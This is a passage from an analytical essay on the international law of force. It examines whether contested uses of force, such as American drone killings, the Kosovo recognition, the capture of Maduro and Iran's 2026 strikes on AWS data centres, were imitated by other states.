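Austria took a middle position that April. It would allow self-defence where the host state harbours or substantially supports the group, or cannot stop it because state authority is completely absent. This resembles the German and Belgian argument, which Brunnée and Toope had thought most likely to win wider support.

### From armed groups to drug boats

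The United States has since extended its claim to attacks at sea. In January 2024 it and Britain bombed the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, after the group attacked ships in the Red Sea. Both governments cited attacks on their own warships, and the United States also told the Council that states had a long-established right to defend merchant vessels. Many of the merchant ships flew the flags of other countries, such as Panama and Liberia. Stahn argues that the strikes relied on the logic of the unwilling or unable test and that self-defence gives no general right to protect international shipping. Russia warned that the American reading would set a dangerous precedent.

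The United States also claimed self-defence against suspected drug smugglers, who, unlike the Houthis, had not fired missiles. On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean, killing eleven people. The Trump administration said the boat was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Trump told Congress that the United States was acting in self-defence because some governments in the region were unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. The administration later said that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. By the end of the year, strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific had killed more than 100 people. Days later, American forces attacked Venezuela.

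This stretches the earlier claim in two ways. First, Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had killed people in armed attacks, whereas smugglers sell a product that kills some of its users. If that is an armed attack, Mexico could say the same of guns trafficked from the United States. Second, the test is meant to justify entering another state's territory, but the boats were in international waters, where navies and coast guards ordinarily stop and board suspected smugglers. Tams notes that military action against pirates on the high seas is governed by separate rules, outside the general law on the use of force. The strikes on boats therefore raise questions about unlawful killing at least as much as about jus ad bellum.

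Other governments gave the claim little support. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, called the strikes murder, and France's foreign minister said they disregarded international law. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for them to stop. Trinidad and Tobago's prime minister welcomed the first strike, but as a blow against traffickers rather than as a lawful use of force under Article 51. Britain, one of the few states to have backed the unwilling or unable test, reportedly stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats because it thought the attacks were illegal.

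## Whether American targeted killing set a precedent for others

A targeted killing is the planned killing of a chosen person. The CIA's first credibly reported drone killing took place on 3 November 2002 (Raja 2010, *Expert Criticizes Targeted Killings, US Drone Attacks*). By January 2013 Presidents Bush and Obama had authorised about 400 targeted strikes outside recognised battlefields, more than 95 per cent of them by drone.

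Between 2010 and 2013, a UN expert, an American analyst and one of Obama's own advisers warned that other governments would follow the American example. Enough time has passed to check whether they were right.

### The warnings

Philip Alston was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. In *Statement by Professor Philip Alston* (2010), he told the council that the rules "being set today" would govern many states in the future. The United States claimed that it could use force against al-Qaeda and "associated forces" in any country. Alston said "it would cause chaos" if other states claimed the same right against people they considered terrorists.

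Two years later the White House largely conceded the point. Obama's counterterrorism adviser, Brennan (2012), said in *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy* that by using armed drones "we are establishing precedents that other nations may follow", and that some of those nations would care less about civilians. He still defended the strikes as lawful because the United States was at war with al-Qaeda and, he said, could strike its members abroad, at least where the host country consented or was unwilling or unable to act. To address the problem of precedent, he wanted the United States to keep to high standards and so persuade others to do the same. A commentator at Lawfare thought the rules he described would help limit how other countries used drones.

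The easiest forecasts to check are in *Reforming U.S. Drone Strike Policies* (Zenko, 2013), a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Zenko estimated that at least a dozen more states and armed groups could have armed drones within ten years. Zenko expected the most likely users to be states that were already attacking or threatening their neighbours with piloted aircraft, such as Israel in Lebanon, Egypt or Syria; Russia in Georgia or Azerbaijan; Turkey in Iraq; and Saudi Arabia in Yemen.

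These warnings combine three predictions: that other states would acquire armed drones, that they would carry out targeted killings abroad, and that they would cite the United States when they did. The first two could come true even if American legal arguments had no influence on other states.

### The spread of armed drones

Armed drones spread faster than Zenko expected. In early 2013 the only countries known to have attacked foreign territory with them were the United States, Britain (in Afghanistan) and perhaps Israel. *Use of armed drones for targeted killings* (Callamard 2020), a UN report by one of Alston's successors, states that by 2020 around 40 states had armed drones or were buying them. Eleven states had allegedly used force with drones since 2015, and at least 20 armed groups had obtained armed or unarmed drones.

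Zenko had also expected drones to add little to what armed groups could already do. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi plants that supply 6 per cent of the world's oil, and the Houthis claimed responsibility. Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have used armed drones on a scale that none of these warnings described.

American legal arguments probably had little to do with the spread of drone strikes. Callamard attributes it to the drones themselves, which are fairly cheap, pose almost no risk to the side that sends them, and are easy to deny having used. American strikes had shown these advantages, but other governments could adopt drones without relying on anyone's view of the law.

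American restraint in exporting armed drones may even have helped Chinese manufacturers. The United States had turned down requests from Pakistan, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A Chinese aerospace spokesperson quoted by Zenko said that because the Americans exported few attack drones, "we're taking advantage of that hole in the market". All four countries were on Callamard's list of users seven years later.

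### Drone killings across borders

Some states that had newly acquired armed drones first used them at home. Pakistan reportedly killed three "high-profile terrorists" in 2015, and Nigeria bombed a Boko Haram base in 2016. Those strikes raise serious human rights questions, but they don't bear on whether states would start killing people in other countries.

Turkey has done what Zenko predicted, openly using drones against the PKK in northern Iraq, including against named officials. In June 2021 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced that Turkish intelligence had killed Selman Bozkır, a senior PKK figure, at Makhmour.

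But Zenko had picked Turkey because it was already attacking its neighbour, so the forecast would probably have come true whatever the United States did. Drones made it easier for Turkey to pick out individuals and strike often.

A drone strike in Yemen killed Saleh al-Samad, the head of the Houthis' governing council, in April 2018. News reports attributed it to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia's partner in the war, and said the drone was Chinese-made. This too is close to what Zenko expected. The coalition had the consent of Yemen's recognised government, so it didn't need the American theory of self-defence. Zenko was wrong about Russia, which later used armed drones in Syria and Ukraine rather than in Georgia or Azerbaijan.

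### China and Naw Kham

China considered a drone killing abroad but decided against it. In October 2011 gunmen killed 13 Chinese sailors on the Mekong river, and China blamed Naw Kham, a drug trafficker based in Myanmar. Liu Yuejin, the head of the public security ministry's anti-drug bureau, later told the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that one plan had been to bomb Naw Kham's hideout with a drone carrying 20 kilograms of TNT. Liu said China dropped the plan "because we were ordered to catch him alive" (Kao, *China considered using drone in Myanmar to kill wanted drug lord*).

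The Irrawaddy, a Burmese news outlet, adds that reaching the camp required a two-kilometre march past likely booby traps, and that Liu's unit had proposed the idea to its superiors. China Digital Times' *Chinese Manhunt Shows Sway, or Softness* reports that Liu gave the *New York Times* a somewhat different explanation, saying that legal restraints and sovereignty were the deciding factors. The two accounts are compatible, since respect for Myanmar's sovereignty could have been the reason for the order, but Liu's superiors have not explained it.

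Police caught Naw Kham in Laos in April 2012, and China executed him the following March. Liu boasted that the operation had not used the Chinese military or harmed a single foreign citizen.

The episode is modest evidence that a rival will not necessarily follow an American example. Chinese officials chose to arrest a man they considered a mass murderer, even though they knew about American drone strikes and the route to his camp was dangerous. But China also had neighbours willing to cooperate and good reason to want a public trial, so the case doesn't show what it would do if a hostile government were sheltering the suspect. These accounts also don't quote Liu as saying that the American strikes inspired the plan.

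### Russian killings

Moscow was killing its enemies abroad long before the United States had armed drones. A Soviet agent killed the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera in Munich in 1959. In February 2004, a car bomb in Qatar killed Zelimkhan Yandarbiyev, a former acting president of separatist Chechnya. A Qatari court convicted two Russian agents and said that Russia's leadership had ordered the killing. Russia denied this and secured both men's return by the end of the year.

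Yandarbiyev was killed fifteen months after the CIA's first drone killing, but before most of the American programme, since seven-eighths of the strikes Zenko counted took place under Obama. In 2006 Russia's parliament passed a law that let the president send the security services to kill alleged terrorists abroad. According to Raja, by 2010 Alston was naming Russia, along with Israel and the United States, as a state with a policy of targeted killing.

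In August 2019 a gunman in a Berlin park shot dead Zelimkhan Khangoshvili, a Georgian citizen who had fought Russian forces in Chechnya. A German court convicted Vadim Krasikov of the murder in 2021 and found that Russian state agencies had ordered it, which Russia denied. After Krasikov returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, the Kremlin acknowledged that he belonged to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, but did not acknowledge ordering the killing.

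Russia has denied responsibility, so it has made no legal claim that could be traced back to the United States. The closest thing to one is the 2006 law, which is only domestic. Putin has praised Krasikov as a patriot who eliminated a "bandit", but that gives a motive, not a legal justification. The denials suggest that Russia expected other governments to treat an admitted killing as a serious breach.

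### Whether anyone cited the United States

The prediction that other states would cite American practice has been the least accurate. Turkey was already making its legal case against the PKK in the 1990s. The few politicians who have cited the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, such as Arun Jaitley and Benjamin Netanyahu, were defending air strikes to the public and did not need American legal doctrine to do it.

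When Israel began openly killing Palestinian militants in 2000, the United States condemned the practice as extrajudicial killing but later adopted it. Any government looking for an example could therefore cite Israel's older one.

India offers rare evidence of which foreign examples officials may discuss in private. In April 2024 unnamed Indian intelligence officers told *The Guardian* that their agency had organised killings in Pakistan, drawing inspiration from Israel's Mossad and the Soviet KGB. One said that officials had discussed Saudi Arabia's murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 and asked why India could not do the same. The Indian government denied the killings. If the officers' account is accurate, it is direct evidence of imitation, although the examples they named were all covert and none was American.

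Brennan's hope that others would copy American standards has also gone largely unmet. By 2020 few countries had subjected drones to parliamentary oversight, according to Callamard, and governments disclosed little about the people they killed. The United States was itself a poor model of openness. It first officially acknowledged the drone killings in Brennan's speech, more than nine years after they began.

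### Whether silence meant acceptance

American practice could have changed the law without anyone citing it, if other states had accepted it by staying silent. Some lawyers argued that they had. Schweiger tested this by searching more than 900 UN debates for what states had said about American drone strikes and targeted killing. Not all states had stayed silent, and some had protested.

Schweiger then applied the legal conditions for acquiescence and found that silence about the drone attacks could not be read as a legal position on targeted killing. Schweiger also considered the imbalance of power between the United States and the states that might have objected, and warned that lawyers who treat a weak state's silence as consent risk helping to legitimise a powerful state's actions.

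The programme's secrecy supports this conclusion. In 2010 the CIA would neither confirm nor deny its drone killings, and Alston's report found that no state had disclosed the full legal basis for its targeted killings. Other governments could hardly have accepted a legal claim that the United States had not fully made. This argument is weaker for the period after Brennan and other officials set out the American position in speeches.

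The governments that knew most about the strikes also often had practical reasons to keep quiet. American drones needed bases, overflight rights and local intelligence, which the United States helped secure with aid and security assistance. But polls that Zenko cites found that 83 per cent of Pakistanis and 81 per cent of Turks opposed American drone strikes. Such disapproval is limited evidence of how a state will act, since Turkey later carried out drone strikes of its own.

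UN debates include only diplomats' public statements, so a search of them would miss private protests and court cases. In 2019 a German appeals court ruled that Germany had to do more to ensure that American drone operations relying on Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, complied with international law. It also found no basis in international law for preventive self-defence. A higher court overturned the ruling in 2020, and the Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in 2025. The litigation still shows that the legality of the strikes remained in dispute in an allied country.

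### Killing another state's officials

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, the Iranian general who led the Quds Force, which runs Iran's military operations abroad. It also killed Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, an Iraqi commander. Callamard calls the strike the first known case in which a state claimed self-defence to justify attacking another state's official in a third state. The unwilling or unable test had been used to justify force against armed groups, but Soleimani belonged to a national army.

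American officials partly treated Soleimani as a terrorist anyway. In its first statement, the Pentagon noted that the United States had designated the Quds Force a terrorist organisation. Within days, Iran's parliament voted to label American forces terrorists. Neither label creates a right to use force, but Iran could now describe an American general much as the United States had described Soleimani.

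The American justification varied with the audience. President Trump said that Soleimani had been plotting "imminent and sinister attacks". The Article 51 report five days later relied on attacks that had already happened. In it, Ambassador Kelly Craft called the strike a response to "an escalating series of armed attacks in recent months", as The New Arab reported, and said it was meant to deter more. The general counsel of the U.S. Department of Defense later gave much the same account, adding the aim of ending Iran's "strategic escalation". This argument is difficult because using force to answer past attacks and deter new ones looks a lot like a reprisal. It works only if the earlier attacks formed a single series that was still under way.

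Few governments supported the strike. Just Security's *Compilation of States’ Reactions to U.S. and Iranian Uses of Force* (2020) sorts governments' statements by whether they took a position on the law. Israel, Britain, Latvia and Kosovo explicitly justified the strike as self-defence. Only Lithuania referred to an imminent attack. China, Russia, Malaysia, Lebanon, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela called the strike illegal. Most other states avoided the legal question, though many American allies signalled sympathy by mentioning earlier Iranian attacks.

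On 8 January, Iran fired missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops and also claimed self-defence. Western governments condemned the attack, but Just Security found no third state that unambiguously called it illegal. China, Russia and Venezuela, which had called the American strike unlawful, said nothing about the legality of Iran's. If silence counts as acceptance of the American strike, then many of the same states accepted the Iranian one too.

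Iran's Mission to the UN called the American reading of Article 51 "extremely arbitrary" in its *Letter dated 29 January 2020* (2020). Iran wrote again on the sixth anniversary of Soleimani's death to insist on American responsibility, according to the text published by Eghtesad Online (2026). Repeated protest by the injured state makes it very hard to argue that the killing has been tacitly accepted as lawful.

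By then Israel had killed more of Iran's leaders. Its attack of 13 June 2025 killed the chief of staff of the armed forces, Mohammad Bagheri, and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, Hossein Salami. The 2026 campaign began with the killing of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The attackers' letters to the Security Council defended each campaign as a whole.

Other governments mostly responded in the same way, which makes their statements poor evidence about whether a state may kill another's leaders. Soleimani's killing was the entire operation, so a government that judged the operation also judged the killing. In a war between states, the law of armed conflict generally lets each side attack the other's military commanders, and Khamenei was commander-in-chief under Iran's constitution. Whether the war itself was lawful is a separate question. To cite his death as a legal precedent for killing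 a rival's leader in peacetime, a government would first have to explain why it was entitled to start a war.

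## Evidence on whether contested uses of force are imitated

Some governments carried out the kind of drone killings that critics of the American programme had predicted, but it is much harder to show that the American example led them to do so. The same difficulty affects every claim that one contested use of force led to another. Counting citations is an unreliable way to measure imitation, because a state may decide to fight before it looks for a precedent to cite, and a state emboldened by an earlier war may never mention it, especially if it denies having attacked anyone.

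Timing is the easiest evidence of imitation to check, but a state that uses force soon after another state did may be responding to a new leader or a sudden crisis instead. Records of a government's deliberations could show whether the earlier case influenced it, but governments usually withhold them for decades. Similar methods are most revealing when a state copies an odd feature of an earlier operation that its own operation did not need. Cases where people predicted imitation and none followed matter just as much, but they are easy to overlook because there is no event to explain.

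*The Way to Hell* (Dothan, 2026) examines three cascades of violations: the bombing of cities in the Second World War, torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the recent growth of targeted killing. Dothan argues that violations spread because no country wants its enemies or neighbours to gain an advantage by breaking rules it still keeps. This is plausible for city bombing, where each side was suffering the other's attacks. It is less clear why this motive would lead a state to invade its neighbour years after another state invaded a different country. Dothan chose extreme cascades to illustrate how violations spread, so the cases can't show how often states don't imitate a violation.

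### Who followed the United States after Iraq

*Can Great Powers Change Fundamental Norms?* (Glaving, 2011), a doctoral dissertation from Aarhus University, compared two attempts by the Bush administration to widen the right of self-defence after 2001, one that won wide support and one that did not. The first was a claimed right to attack states that harboured terrorists, which the administration used in Afghanistan, and the second was a claimed right to use preventive force, which it used in Iraq. Glaving held that a new norm reaches a tipping point once it has the backing of at least a third of states, along with major powers, international organisations and some of the states most likely to become targets. After that point, Glaving expected other governments to begin claiming the right too, and the law to incorporate it.

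Glaving coded what governments said at the UN. Ninety states supported the war in Afghanistan and 6 opposed it, while 46 supported the war in Iraq and 81 opposed it. Russia, China and France backed the first war and opposed the second. Glaving concluded that the United States had changed the rule on states that harbour terrorists but failed to win acceptance for preventive force.

The conclusion about Iraq is safer, because only about a quarter of the UN's members supported the war and many governments objected openly. The conclusion about Afghanistan depends on treating support for a particular war as support for a rule. Glaving also treated silence as endorsement, and about half the UN's members took no clear position on Afghanistan. The later research on silence gives good reason not to count them as supporters.

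These figures measure acceptance, so the dissertation's survey of what other governments said and did about striking first is more useful for studying imitation. Some governments spoke of preventive strikes, and others only of pre-emptive ones, which aim to stop an attack that is about to happen.

| State | What it said | Preventive attack by 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, February 2003 | Pre-emptive attacks were not an exclusive American right | None |
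| France, 2003 | It might act first against an explicit and confirmed threat | None |
| India, April 2003 | Pakistan deserved such a strike more than any other country | None |
| Pakistan, in reply | India was a fit case for one | None |
| Japan, April 2003 | It could strike if North Korea was about to launch a missile | None |
| Taiwan, April 2003 | It could strike if China was preparing to attack | None |
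| Iran, August 2004 | It would not wait for others to attack its nuclear sites | None |
| Russia, September 2004 | It did not rule out striking terrorists first | None |
| Israel | It did not acknowledge the attack | Syria, 2007 |

None of the governments that borrowed the language carried out a preventive attack in this period. India explained within days that its comparison had been rhetorical. North Korea made its threat a month before the invasion of Iraq, so it was responding to American doctrine and its own fear of attack. Israel was the only government that did carry out a preventive attack, and it said nothing. It had its own precedent in the Osirak raid of 1981, so it hardly needed an American one.

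Even when states could have invoked the more widely accepted claim, they did not always fight. After gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai in 2008, many governments supported India's right to defend itself, but India decided that war with a nuclear-armed neighbour was too dangerous.

The Iraq case cannot show what would have happened if the United States had kept acting on its doctrine of preventive force, because it partly abandoned that doctrine. President Bush kept promoting preventive force, mentioning it in 12 per cent of his speeches on the use of force in 2006, a higher share than in the year of the invasion. But from 2004 he no longer claimed that the United States could use it without the Security Council, and President Obama dropped the claim altogether. When the United States returned to something like preventive force, against Iran in 2025 and 2026, it fought alongside Israel,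 which had used such force since 1981. Russia's case for invading Ukraine in 2022 is the best candidate for imitation by a rival, because Putin's speech on the day of the invasion argued for a preventive war, though his formal legal claim was self-defence.

### Votes as a measure of contagion

In *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, Dothan, Kovac and Spruk try to measure how violations have spread over almost the whole history of the UN. Their theory is that democracies generally follow the law with one another but start to break it when they have to deal with autocracies that break it. In their theory, compliance can also spread when several countries become democratic at about the same time.

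The study identified 188 resolutions about violations of international law between 1946 and 2023. Its main results use 75 of them, each paired with the countries that voted on it, for about 8,500 observations. Each observation compares the voting state with the violator on ratings of democracy, political stability and the rule of law. A vote for the resolution counts as compliance with international law.

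States were more likely to vote for the resolution if their governments were rated better than the violator's. In the simplest model, a one-unit rise in this difference, which ranges from about minus 5 to 7, was associated with a rise of 4.5 percentage points in the chance of a vote in favour. With the fullest set of controls, the figure fell to 2.1 points. Dothan and colleagues also analysed democracies and autocracies separately, and found the pattern among democracies but no reliable effect among autocracies.

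Dothan and colleagues use voting data to show that states resembling a violator are less willing to condemn it, and they conclude that non-compliance probably spreads first to those states. The data don't establish this, because a government may refuse to condemn an invasion and never attack anyone itself. Detecting imitation would require checking whether states commit more violations after a similar state has committed one. The votes are better evidence of how much criticism a violator can expect, which could affect the next government's decision to use force.

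The coding also raises doubts. The list of resolutions includes the 2008 request for an advisory opinion on Kosovo, with Serbia entered as the violator. Serbia drafted that request, so governments that voted to help Serbia are counted as having voted against Serbia. The list also includes some Security Council resolutions, on which only fifteen states vote. It has no resolution condemning the United States, although the General Assembly deplored the American invasions of Grenada and Panama, so it provides little evidence about whether American conduct spreads.

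Dothan and colleagues report much larger effects, particularly among long-established democracies, when they replace the votes with a compliance score for each country and year. But they built this score partly from the same measure of difference that they use to explain it, so some of the relationship results from how the score was constructed.

### Seizures of territory since 1945

*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) counts attempts to take land, which is closer to what is needed to study imitation. Earlier researchers had concluded that a norm of territorial integrity made conquest much rarer after 1945 and nearly ended it after 1975. Altman collected more complete data and found that this was true only of attempts to conquer whole states. Attempts to take part of a state remained far more common than those researchers had thought.

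Methods of conquest also changed. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. More recent attackers tend to seize a small area and hope to avoid war, a move known as a fait accompli. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman infers that the risk of war holds states back, and finds little evidence that the norm against changing borders did much to suppress conquest or war.

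If that is right, breaking the norm can't remove much restraint, because the norm was not providing much. This weakens the idea that one successful land grab causes others by damaging a rule, but governments may still learn from each other's operations. Many states have come to favour small, undefended targets. They may have copied one another, or each may have worked out for itself that such places are easy to take, and counts of attempts can't distinguish between these explanations.

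In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) find that the economic or ethnic value of disputed land largely fails to explain why disputes escalate. They suggest that people often seize land to be seen seizing it. In their theory, many attempts begin with military officers who want to advance their careers, a motive that does not depend on precedents set by other countries.

Russia's seizure of Crimea fits the newer pattern only in part. Russia took one region and tried to avoid a wider war, but the region had about two million residents and Ukrainian troops. The invasion of February 2022, less than two years after Altman's article, does not fit at all, but one exception, however large, does not overturn a trend across decades.

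### Whether Kosovo encouraged secession

Before Kosovo declared independence in 2008, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, warned that recognition would cause a chain reaction in the Balkans and elsewhere. Spain and Slovakia withheld recognition largely because they feared encouraging separatists at home.

Fazal and Griffiths (2014), in *Membership Has Its Privileges*, compiled data on secessionist movements from 1816 to 2011 and found that they became significantly more common after 1945. Most earlier work had looked for local causes, but Fazal and Griffiths argue that changes in international security, trade and norms made statehood more attractive. On their account, separatists respond to what the rest of the world will accept, so the recognition of Kosovo could have encouraged some of them. But the rise they describe began about sixty years before Kosovo's declaration, and their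 data stop three years after it.

The chain reaction is hard to see in later events. The only newly independent country to have joined the UN since 2008 is South Sudan, which left Sudan in 2011 under a peace agreement signed before Kosovo's declaration. Catalonia's regional parliament declared independence in 2017, but its dispute with Madrid had worsened after Spain's Constitutional Court cut back the region's autonomy in 2010. The clearest example came from Russia, which had predicted the chain reaction and in 2008 recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that had already broken away in the early 1990s.

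These cases don't rule out an effect from Kosovo. A movement can gain members or harden its demands without declaring independence, and separatists who expected recognition may have turned down compromises. Measuring such effects would require comparing movements before and after 2008 and allowing for the financial crisis that began that year.

### How much law restrains Russia, China and Britain

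Breaking a rule can free other states to act only if the rule was restraining them. Green (2023), in *To what extent, comparatively, might changes in international law constrain the use*, assessed how far international law might restrain Russia, China and Britain up to about 2040. The paper, written for an office of the British defence ministry, is one international lawyer's forecast, based on each country's record and legal positions rather than on a dataset.

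Green expects few new treaties on military force and thinks most legal change will come from new readings of existing rules. Green also expects law to influence all three countries, but rarely as the most important factor, and to constrain Britain most. Even so, British governments of every kind have been willing to break it, including by sending large forces abroad.

Russia is the least promising case for legal restraint. It has widely used private military companies that its own law forbids, which Green takes as a strong sign that international rules won't stop it from using them either. Green also expects law to have almost no effect on Russian cyber operations. Yet Russia made legal claims to justify its invasion of Ukraine, and it may welcome rules that protect it more than they restrict it, as in outer space.

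In Green's view, China has more to lose, because it wants a reputation as a responsible great power and its economic plans depend on other countries' cooperation. Green thought that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made a Chinese attack on Taiwan less likely, whereas some commentators thought it would embolden China. Green's reason was that China could see how badly the war was going for Russia, how NATO had responded and how heavy the sanctions were. Governments had condemned the invasion largely in legal terms, so the law contributed to that deterrent. On this reasoning, a contested war can make other states more cautious as easily as it can lead them to copy it.

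Green also writes that Russia and China regard Western violations as hypocrisy and use them to legitimate their own breaches, "at least politically". Their speeches fit that account, but this does not mean that the Western violations caused the later breaches.

### Russia without Kosovo

Russia used force in its neighbours' separatist conflicts well before NATO bombed Yugoslavia. In 1992 Russian troops in Moldova fought on the side of separatists in Transnistria, and Russia had peacekeepers and passport-holders in South Ossetia long before Kosovo declared independence. The Georgian attack on Tskhinvali in August 2008 gave Russia an occasion to fight, and NATO's promise that April that Georgia would one day become a member gave it a motive. These conditions would have existed even if Kosovo had remained a Serbian province.

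The recognition of Abkhazia and South Ossetia is different, because Kosovo probably affected Russia's policy on it, though the war with Georgia may have mattered more to the final decision. Russia had declined to recognise either region for about fifteen years before it acted on its warning about Kosovo. On 6 March 2008, within weeks of the first Western recognitions of Kosovo, it withdrew from the trade restrictions that former Soviet states had placed on Abkhazia, and in April Putin ordered closer official ties with both regions. The March decision came before NATO's promise to Georgia, so that promise cannot explain it. After recognising the two regions, Russia could keep troops there by agreement with governments it treated as sovereign.

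In a television documentary a year after Russia took Crimea, Putin described how he made the decision. He said he had met his security chiefs through the night of 22 to 23 February 2014 to discuss how to rescue Viktor Yanukovych, who had fled Kyiv, and at the end of the meeting had told them to start work on returning Crimea to Russia. The account is self-serving, but it places the decision in the middle of a crisis in which Russia feared losing its influence in Ukraine and perhaps its naval base. Nothing in it suggests that Russia had been waiting for a legal argument.

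The way Crimea left Ukraine looks more like a copy. On 6 March its parliament voted to join Russia directly. Five days later it added a step by declaring independence first, and the declaration cited the International Court of Justice's opinion on Kosovo. The added step could be imitation, but Russian law offers another explanation. A 2001 statute let Russia admit part of a foreign country only by treaty with that country, and Ukraine would never have signed one. Members of the Russian parliament had proposed changing the statute. Making Crimea a state for a day let Russia sign a treaty with Crimea itself, so the statute didn't need to change.

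Russia would probably have fought Georgia in 2008 and taken Crimea in 2014 even if Kosovo had never become independent. Without Kosovo, it might not have recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia when it did, and it would have had to defend the annexation of Crimea with different arguments. These are judgments about likelihood, since the Russian government's files are closed.

The same history is harder to imagine without the war of 1999. NATO's bombing convinced many Russian officials that the alliance would use force without the Security Council, which may have made Russia more hostile to NATO's expansion. If so, the war contributed to Russia's later actions by frightening or angering its leaders. Russia's own experience may also have mattered. Western governments imposed no serious economic sanctions on Russia after its 2008 war with Georgia, so by 2014 Putin had a recent example of the consequences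 of a short war against a neighbour.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. American officials called the raid a law enforcement operation with military support. At the Security Council two days later, the American ambassador, Michael Waltz, denied that the United States was at war with Venezuela. The United States had not recognised Maduro as president since 2019. But President Trump also raised matters that had little to do with an arrest, saying that the United States would run Venezuela for a time and talking about its oil.

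The legal argument was weak. A state may not make arrests in another country without that country's consent, and drug charges do not show that an armed attack has occurred. Refusing to recognise Maduro might affect whether he had immunity in an American court, but the ban on force protects Venezuela whoever governs it. In an opinion released later that month, the Justice Department found that the president had authority under American law but did not settle whether international law allowed the raid.

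Critics immediately warned that other states would copy the raid. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, asked what would stop China from claiming the same authority over Taiwan's leaders, or Putin from using a similar justification to abduct Ukraine's president. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, worried that Russia would use the raid to justify its war in Ukraine and China would use it to justify invading Taiwan. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the raid a dangerous precedent.

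Other commentators replied that law had never restrained Russia or China. This is hard to dispute in Russia's case. It had been waging a full-scale war on Ukraine for almost four years, and in the first days of that war its forces had reportedly tried to kill or capture President Volodymyr Zelensky. Moscow also had its own precedent from 1979, when Soviet troops stormed the palace of Afghanistan's leader, Hafizullah Amin, and killed him.

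The reply is only partly right for China. China's decision about Taiwan will depend mainly on whether it thinks it can win, whether the United States would fight and what the war would do to its economy. But if Green is right that Chinese leaders take sanctions and condemnation into account, the raid could influence them by making other governments less willing to sanction or condemn China. This would happen because the United States had lost credibility, whether or not China cited the raid.

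China also has an unusual reason not to cite the raid on Caracas. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it maintains that the law on force between states does not apply there. Comparing an attack on Taiwan to the raid would imply that Taiwan is a foreign country. China also doesn't need the American precedent to describe such an attack as law enforcement. In 2024 it issued guidelines for prosecuting supporters of Taiwanese independence, with the death penalty in the gravest cases, and in October 2025 police in Chongqing opened an investigation into a Taiwanese legislator, Puma Shen. Chinese state television had already shown soldiers attacking a mock-up that resembled Taiwan's presidential office in 2015.

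Both governments condemned the raid and called for Maduro's release. Some Chinese social media users suggested the raid as a model for Taiwan, but their government treated it as a violation of Venezuelan sovereignty. Trump rejected the comparison in an interview a few days later, arguing that Venezuela had sent drugs and criminals into the United States and that Taiwan had done nothing similar to China. This was another claim that a case was special because of its facts, and China could still cite different facts to make a similar claim about Taiwan.

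China had not invaded Taiwan by early December 2026, but this is very weak evidence against the warnings, because an invasion would take long preparation and nobody had said that the raid would bring one within a year. It is also hard to blame the raid for Chinese pressure on Taiwan, since China had held large military exercises around the island only days earlier. Russia was not showing restraint in Ukraine before the raid. It had reportedly tried to seize Zelensky in 2022, so an attempt after January 2026 would not have been new.

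Any later effect of Maduro's seizure will also be hard to separate from the effect of the war on Iran. Eight weeks after seizing him, the United States joined Israel in a campaign that began by killing Iran's supreme leader. A government that drew lessons from American conduct in 2026 would have had both events in mind, and the killing was more extreme.

Other states have had much longer to imitate an older case, the American invasion of Panama in December 1989. Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, surrendered to American troops on 3 January 1990, and an American court convicted him of drug offences. The General Assembly deplored the invasion by 75 votes to 20, with 40 abstentions. Neither Russia nor China captured a foreign leader and put him on trial in the 36 years before the United States repeated the operation in Caracas.

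## Attacks on data centres in the 2026 Iran war

On 1 March 2026, within two days of the start of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) describes this as the first documented deliberate targeting of commercial data centres in a military operation. In 2024, according to Georgia Tech, Ukrainian hackers had destroyed data held in a centre with links to Russia's military.

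Most of the data centres attacked in this war were general-purpose cloud facilities, which run banking apps as well as AI. They are only roughly comparable to a site where a rival trains its most advanced models, but no closer case exists.

### The strikes of March

The data centres belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power and storage. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon confirmed late on 2 March that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the Emirates and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain. Accounts differ by a day on when some of the strikes took place. It is unclear whether the drone in Bahrain missed the data centre or was aimed at something else.

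The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food delivery apps. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran later argued that American forces had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, the British defence think tank RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran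 knew whether any military was using the sites. It suggests other motives, such as frightening investors away from the Gulf, hurting companies that support the American stock market and making ordinary people feel the effects of the war.

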